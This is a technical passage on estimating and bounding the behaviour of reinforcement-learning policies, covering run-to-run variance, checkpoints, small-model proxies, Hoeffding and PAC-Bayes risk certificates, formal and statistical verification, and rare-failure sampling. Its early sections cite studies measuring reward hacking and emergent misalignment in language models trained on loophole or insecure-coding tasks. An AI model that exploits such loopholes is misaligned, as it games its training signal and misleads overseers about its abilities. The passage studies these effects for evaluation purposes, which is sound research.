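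A starting model's earlier training can also change what reinforcement learning does to it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied reward hacking in models released before reinforcement learning became a standard part of training, because earlier reinforcement learning could interact with the hacking or mask it. A hacking rate measured in a run that starts from one of those models may not apply to a newer model that has already had reinforcement learning.

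### Using successive checkpoints of one run

Evaluating ten checkpoints from one run takes little compute, but it is not equivalent to evaluating ten independent runs. Each checkpoint is what the pipeline would have produced if it had stopped at that step, and it is affected by the same chance events as the checkpoints before it. Suppose that, across repeated runs, the scores at the ten checkpoints have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The variance of their average is then (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10, or 91%, of the variance of a single score, so the ten checkpoints estimate the mean about as precisely as 1.1 independent runs would.

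Earlier checkpoints can also differ systematically from the finished policy. In one run studied by Schreiber and Goldstein, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. An analyst who averaged over the checkpoints would have underestimated the finished policy's misalignment, and one who stopped at step 8 would have missed it.

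Checkpoints help identify when a behaviour appeared in a run, but the timing may differ in the next run. For another model in the same study, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

### Using smaller models

Training a smaller model repeatedly gives independent samples, but from a different training pipeline. Applying the results to the full-size model requires an argument that links the two pipelines, preferably supported by a test.

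The emergent misalignment results show how a small model can be a misleading substitute for a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in models with more than 200 billion weights. A team using an 8-billion-weight substitute could have run it many times, obtained a narrow interval around zero, and wrongly concluded that the large model would show no effect. The spread of results can also change with model size, as it did between the 7- and 32-billion-weight coding models.

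A result from one model may not hold for another, even one of similar size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models the same training in an environment with a loophole, then measured reward hacking on a different programming test. The rate was 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen3-8B.

Deng and colleagues provide the best case for substituting small models for large ones, because they tested whether findings from a small model transfer to a larger one. They used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model to build a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for every training problem. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities with a rule fitted to the small model's runs. To predict the 4-billion-weight model, they measured how that model answered each problem before reinforcement learning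 and started the simulation from those measurements.

The simulator's predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the larger model. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the larger model.

The advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. In estimating the step by which a fifth of runs have turned to hacking, the simulator had an error of 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs. This matters to an analyst who is more worried about an unusually early failure than a typical one. The test also used the same problems, the same loophole and models from one family, so it supports extrapolating from 0.6 to 4 billion weights under those conditions, but not to a model a hundred times larger.

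### What one run can establish

One training run is enough to show that a pipeline can produce a behaviour, such as cheating on tests. The analyst can also study the resulting policy without repeating the training, by running more episodes or bounding its expected loss with a risk certificate.

One training run alone cannot give a useful estimate of how often the pipeline produces the behaviour. If the analyst specified the behaviour in advance, the 95% lower bound on its probability is 5% when the run shows it, and the 95% upper bound is 95% when it doesn't. Running more episodes of the trained policy doesn't change either bound.

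The lower bound fails if the analyst defined the behaviour only after noticing it. If a pipeline has a thousand possible oddities, each with an independent 0.1% chance of appearing in a given run, there is a 63% chance that the run has at least one. Whichever oddity the analyst finds will appear in only 0.1% of runs.

Some practitioners argue that one seed can be enough if the measurement varies little within the run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, allows a single seed for a system that speeds up text generation by having a small model guess the next words. The measurement is how many guesses the main model accepts, and the guide estimates its uncertainty from the spread over prompts and sampling settings. The guide rejects single-seed evidence for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, or for a claim that a method is stable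 across runs.

The second half of that advice is sound, but the first needs an additional assumption, because testing on more prompts, like running more episodes, doesn't show what another seed would produce. The *Why2Speak* runs had clear results over conversations, but the sign differed between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared the two kinds of uncertainty by repeating one recipe with new seeds, and found that training variance was roughly twice what the usual error bar from test questions suggested.

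An analyst with one run per pipeline can borrow a standard deviation from similar experiments. Suppose the new pipeline scores 2 points higher than the old one. With a borrowed standard deviation of 0.5 points per run, the 95% interval for the true difference is 0.6 to 3.4. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it is −0.8 to 4.8. Both standard deviations are within the range reported for the coding models, so whether the interval excludes zero depends on a value that can't be estimated from the two runs. Sahu and Pandey estimate that if training varied as much as theirs did, a single-run improvement of the size usually published for such agents would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

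## Bounding the behaviour of one finished policy

A finished policy's weights are fixed, so fresh episodes can bound its behaviour whatever distribution the policy came from. The episodes must be independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will be used.

### A bound from fresh episodes

First, give every episode a loss between 0 and 1. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or it can be a rescaled return, (b − return)/(b − a), if returns always lie between a and b. Let L be the policy's true expected loss and L̂ its average loss over M independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

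L ≤ L̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2M))

The probability refers to the draw of the test episodes, which might be unusually easy. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If the policy failed in 20 of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whatever the average loss, although failures that are rare also vary less. A tighter bound uses the function

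kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which measures how far apart two failure rates are. The upper bound is the largest L for which kl(L̂‖L) is at most ln(1/δ)/M. For 20 failures in 1,000 episodes it is 3.3%. For no failures it is 0.3%, which is the earlier zero-failure bound with episodes in place of training runs.

M is the number of episodes, not time steps. A thousand steps from one episode share a starting state and a history, so they may contain little more information than a single observation.

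### Choosing the best of several runs

Suppose a team trains 100 policies, tests each on 1,000 episodes, keeps the one with the fewest failures and reports a Hoeffding bound on its failure rate computed from those same episodes. If every policy fails half the time, each bound has only a 0.7% chance of being wrong. But the team has picked the policy with the luckiest episodes, so the bound it reports has about a 53% chance of being wrong.

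One fix is to use the first episodes only to choose a policy, then run 1,000 new episodes with that policy. The margin is then 0.039 again, regardless of how many candidates there were.

The other repair keeps the original episodes and applies a union bound. Each of the K policies gets an error probability of δ/K, so all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the margin becomes

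√(ln(K/δ) / (2M))

With 1,000 episodes per policy, this is 0.055 for 20 policies and 0.062 for 100. The bound holds however the policy is selected, and even if all the policies were run from the same starting states.

Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes usually takes fewer episodes in total than using a union bound. To get a margin of 0.039 for the best of 20 policies, the union bound requires 2,000 episodes for each, or 40,000 in total. Choosing the best policy from 1,000 episodes each and then testing it on 1,000 fresh ones takes 21,000. The union bound is more useful when no further testing is possible.

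K has to count every candidate the analyst could have chosen after seeing the results. If a team tests ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs and picks the best, K is 200.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound divides δ equally, but the analyst could give promising policies larger shares, as long as the shares are fixed before the test. A policy with share P then adds ln(1/P) to the penalty instead of ln K. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this idea to infinitely many policies, such as all possible weights of a network. The procedure has five steps:

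1. Choose a prior P, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing the evaluation data. It might be a normal distribution centred on the weights from training.
2. Collect M independent evaluation episodes.
3. Choose a posterior Q, another distribution over policies. This choice may use the evaluation data in any way.
4. Calculate KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over policies drawn from Q. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from it.
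5. Find the largest expected loss L(Q) that satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√M/δ)) / M

The result is a risk certificate, a bound on expected loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation data. The bound holds for every Q at once, so the analyst may search for a good one.

For example, let P and Q be normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every weight. KL(Q‖P) is then the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.1 and the centres are 1 apart, the divergence is 50. With 1,000 episodes, an observed loss of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the certificate is about 0.11. If the centres are 10 apart, the divergence is 5,000 and the certificate is useless.

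The second step is more complicated in reinforcement learning because a different policy would have produced different episodes, whereas image classifiers with different weights can all be scored on the same test images. The analyst has to either run policies drawn from Q or reweight existing episodes by how probable each would have been under those policies.

The certificate applies to a randomised policy that draws new weights from Q for each episode. It doesn't bound the loss of the policy at the centre of Q. An expected loss of 0.05 could mean that 5% of the draws always fail.

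The analyst chooses Q's centre and width, so Q is also not the pipeline's policy distribution. For example, Q could be a narrow distribution around one trained policy even if another training run would end far outside it. "Posterior" here means only that Q may depend on the evaluation data. The bound doesn't require Q to follow from P by Bayes' rule, or training to behave like Bayesian sampling.

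If the policy is fixed and fresh episodes are available, Hoeffding's inequality or the kl bound is simpler than PAC-Bayes and usually tighter. PAC-Bayes is worth its penalty when the same data must also be used to choose or adjust something.

#### Certifying predictions of the return

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trained five policies for each of five simulated robots with REDQ, a relative of SAC that uses ten critics. They froze each policy after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, ran 100 episodes to build a certificate, and ran another 100 to check it.

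The loss here is the squared error of a second network that predicts the policy's discounted return, not the policy's failure rate. The prior and posterior are distributions over that network's weights. A policy that always made a robot fall over immediately could therefore get an excellent certificate, because its return would be easy to predict.

They divided the 100 episodes into portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 to keep the KL penalty small. The posterior from one portion became the prior for the next, so the penalty at each stage measured only a small change from the previous posterior. At every stage they bounded the new predictor's error minus half the previous predictor's error, then added half the previous bound.

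The table gives the range over the five policies for this six-stage method, with errors scaled by the largest return observed on the task:

| Robot and training steps | Error in new episodes | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 300,000 | 0.038–0.044 | 0.068–0.078 |
| Half-Cheetah, 300,000 | 0.021–0.047 | 0.040–0.078 |
| Hopper, 300,000 | 0.041–0.061 | 0.069–0.139 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 0.035–0.072 | 0.054–0.127 |
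| Humanoid, 300,000 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.163–0.288 |
| Hopper, 100,000 | 0.004–0.228 | 0.215–2.850 |

For fully trained policies, the certificates were between 1.5 and 2.9 times the error in new episodes, which is tight for bounds of this kind. They were much looser for some half-trained policies, such as a Hopper policy with a certificate of 1.629 and an error of 0.004.

Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that more stages generally tighten the bound, but their detailed results support this less than their summary does. A single split, with half the episodes used for the prior and half for the bound, gave a lower certificate than six stages for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies.

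A more serious weakness is that the theorem requires independent data, but the method treats time steps from the same episode as separate data points. Keeping only every third or fifth step reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. Even if rewards were independent from step to step, discounted returns five steps apart would have a correlation of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The six-stage certificates exceeded the error in new episodes for all 75 saved policies, which is encouraging but doesn't establish the stated confidence level.

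#### Allowing for dependent steps

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, build the dependence into the bound and place the posterior over the weights of the policy itself. Their certificate is a lower bound on the expected discounted return. For T episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R, it equals the estimated return minus

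√( R²(1 − γ^(2H)) / (T(1 − γ²)) · τ · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) )

The first factor measures how sensitive the average return is to individual rewards. Changing the reward at step h alters the average return by at most γ^(h−1)R/T, and the factor is the sum of the squares of these bounds. For independent data, a standard inequality converts such a sum into a margin. Zitouni and colleagues use a version for Markov chains, which multiplies the sum by τ, a scaled mixing time. The mixing time is the number of steps until the environment's state hardly depends on where it started.

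The experiments used 100 episodes of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. If KL(Q‖P) were zero, the margin would be 1.2% of the largest possible return for τ = 1, 12% for τ = 100 and 37% for τ = 1,000. A divergence of 10 would more than double each figure. For a single fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 10.7% when each episode is treated as one observation, with no assumption about mixing. The new bound is therefore tighter for such a policy only if τ is below about 85.

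The true τ is unknown for these environments, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly correlations in the rewards and state features fade, and keep the largest estimate so far. Overestimating τ only loosens the certificate, but underestimating it makes the certificate tighter than it should be. The estimate could easily be too low if a robot has two long-lasting ways of moving and the test episodes contain only one. The episodes come from the policy at the centre of Q, so their rewards need reweighting, and the bound also assumes that the reweighted rewards stay between 0 and R.

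PB-SAC recalculates the certificate every 20,000 steps and uses it to guide training. On four simulated robots, it performed about as well as ordinary SAC, and the certified return rose as the policies improved. The gap between certified and estimated return appears only in graphs, so it is hard to compare with other methods. A run of a million steps yields 50 certificates, each with 90% confidence. Anyone who picks the checkpoint with the best certificate has to correct for the selection, for example by dividing δ by 50.

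### Verification and statistical model checking

Sampling episodes leaves open the possibility of an untested situation in which the policy fails. Formal verification tries to rule this out by proof. The methods differ in how much of the environment they include:

| Method | Input | Guarantee | Recent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of single decisions | Network, region of observations, set of unsafe outputs | No observation in the region leads to an unsafe output | Small fully connected networks |
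| Probabilistic model checking | Policy, explicit model of the environment, formal property | The probability of the property in the model | Models with few enough states to explore |
| Statistical model checking | Policy, simulator, property of a finite episode, tolerance ε, error probability δ | With confidence 1 − δ, a violation has probability at most ε | A simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables |

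#### Single decisions

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The input region contains every sensor reading within a certain noise range of the true one. The property to verify is that the network scores "left" or "right" above "forward" for every reading in that region.

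An exact solver searches the region for a violation and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate outer limits on the network's outputs over the region. If those limits exclude the unsafe outputs, the policy is safe throughout the region.

The limits can be far too wide. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input x between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each copy gives limits of −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal pieces narrows the limits to −0.1 and 0.1. Verifiers split regions in the same way until they reach an answer, but with many inputs the number of pieces can be enormous.

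The policies in the survey's comparison are fully connected networks for small tasks such as CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and aircraft collision avoidance. Mapping every unsafe input exactly took 6,352 seconds on one aircraft task. A probabilistic method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

A proof about single decisions doesn't cover whole episodes, because individually acceptable errors can add up to a crash. Whether the methods work also depends on the type of network. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods can't effectively verify policies with internal memory. Marzari and colleagues regard verifying Transformers, the networks behind large language models, as an open problem too.

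#### Whole episodes

Probabilistic model checking analyses the policy and its environment together. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the usual workflow. The analyst writes a model of the environment, with all its transition probabilities, and a formal property such as "the agent reaches the goal without a collision". Fixing the policy turns the model into a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then checks the property on this chain, exploring only the relevant states where possible.

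Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so the analyst must simplify them. MOSAIC, a method discussed in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), replaces the policy and environment with an abstract model that a model checker can handle. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead simplifies the policy, extracting small controllers from trained networks and verifying those. The controllers' scores over sampled episodes, usually more than 2,000 of them, were close to the verified values. These values apply to the extracted controllers, and the original networks may behave differently.

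Statistical model checking needs only a simulator. It runs independent episodes, checks each for a violation and stops when it has enough evidence. For example, 459 episodes without a violation are enough to show with 99% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 1%. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so the method works for policies that are too complex to verify exactly.

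*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) used these thresholds for a cart-pole system and a quadrotor. The method trains a policy on a set of scenarios and tests it on new ones. If the test finds violations, the method adds the scenarios where they occurred to the training set, trains the policy further and restarts the test. When a policy passes, the method enlarges the range of starting states and repeats the process.

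The regions on which the final policies passed were 6 times (cart) and 224 times (quadrotor) as large as the regions that a mathematical proof covered for a simple linear controller. By comparison, four SAC-based methods violated the safety limits in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios even though their training returns had levelled off at similar values, so a high average return was poor evidence of safety.

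Curcio and colleagues apply the guarantee only to the final policy that passes a new test, but repeated attempts still create a selection problem. A policy with a violation rate just above 1% has about a 1% chance of passing, so if the procedure tested 50 such policies in turn, the chance of at least one passing would be 39%. Dividing δ by the maximum number of attempts corrects for this. For 50 attempts, the required number of violation-free episodes rises from 459 to 848.

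### When the environment changes

All these guarantees cover only the environment that was tested or modelled. Curcio and colleagues' linear controller was mathematically proved safe, but it failed on a real quadrotor in the wind from a large fan because the proof assumed a simplified model of the aircraft. Statistical certificates have the same weakness. An early cart policy passed its test in simulation but couldn't stabilise the real pole. The final policies, which had passed on a larger region, worked on the hardware.

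The analyst can sometimes allow for a limited change in conditions between testing and use. If no scenario is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. For example, if the failure rate in testing is at most 1% and c = 5, the rate in use is at most 5%. If 3% of scenarios in use never occur in testing and the rest occur in the same proportions, the bound rises from 1% to about 4%, even if the policy fails in every new scenario. The analyst has to estimate c and the share of new scenarios from knowledge of the environment, because the test episodes don't contain that information.

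### Rare failures

A one-in-a-million chance of failure per episode matters if a policy will run for a billion episodes. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure. Estimating a rate of that size with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million episodes.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds 5, where gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The probability of a crash is about 2.9 in 10 million. If the analyst draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 5, about half the episodes end in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by the ratio of the gust's original probability density to its new one. A thousand episodes estimate the crash probability with a standard error of about 7.5%.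 Ordinary sampling would need roughly 600 million episodes for the same precision.

Splitting is an alternative when a failure develops in stages. The analyst defines intermediate levels, such as increasing angles of tilt, saves the states in which episodes reach each level, and starts new simulations from them. If one in ten simulations gets from each level to the next, an event six levels away has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand short simulations can roughly estimate that probability. Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

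Both methods depend on knowing roughly how the policy fails. If the drone also crashes in gusts below −5, samples centred on 5 will almost never include such a gust. The estimate would then be half the true probability, and its small standard error would make it look accurate. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the unsolved problems in verifying policies.

### The next training run

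A certificate applies to one set of weights, or to one chosen distribution over weights. A policy that is trained further needs a new test, and so does any policy from another run of the same pipeline. The certificates of the five half-trained Hopper policies, which differed only in their seeds, ranged from 0.215 to 2.850.
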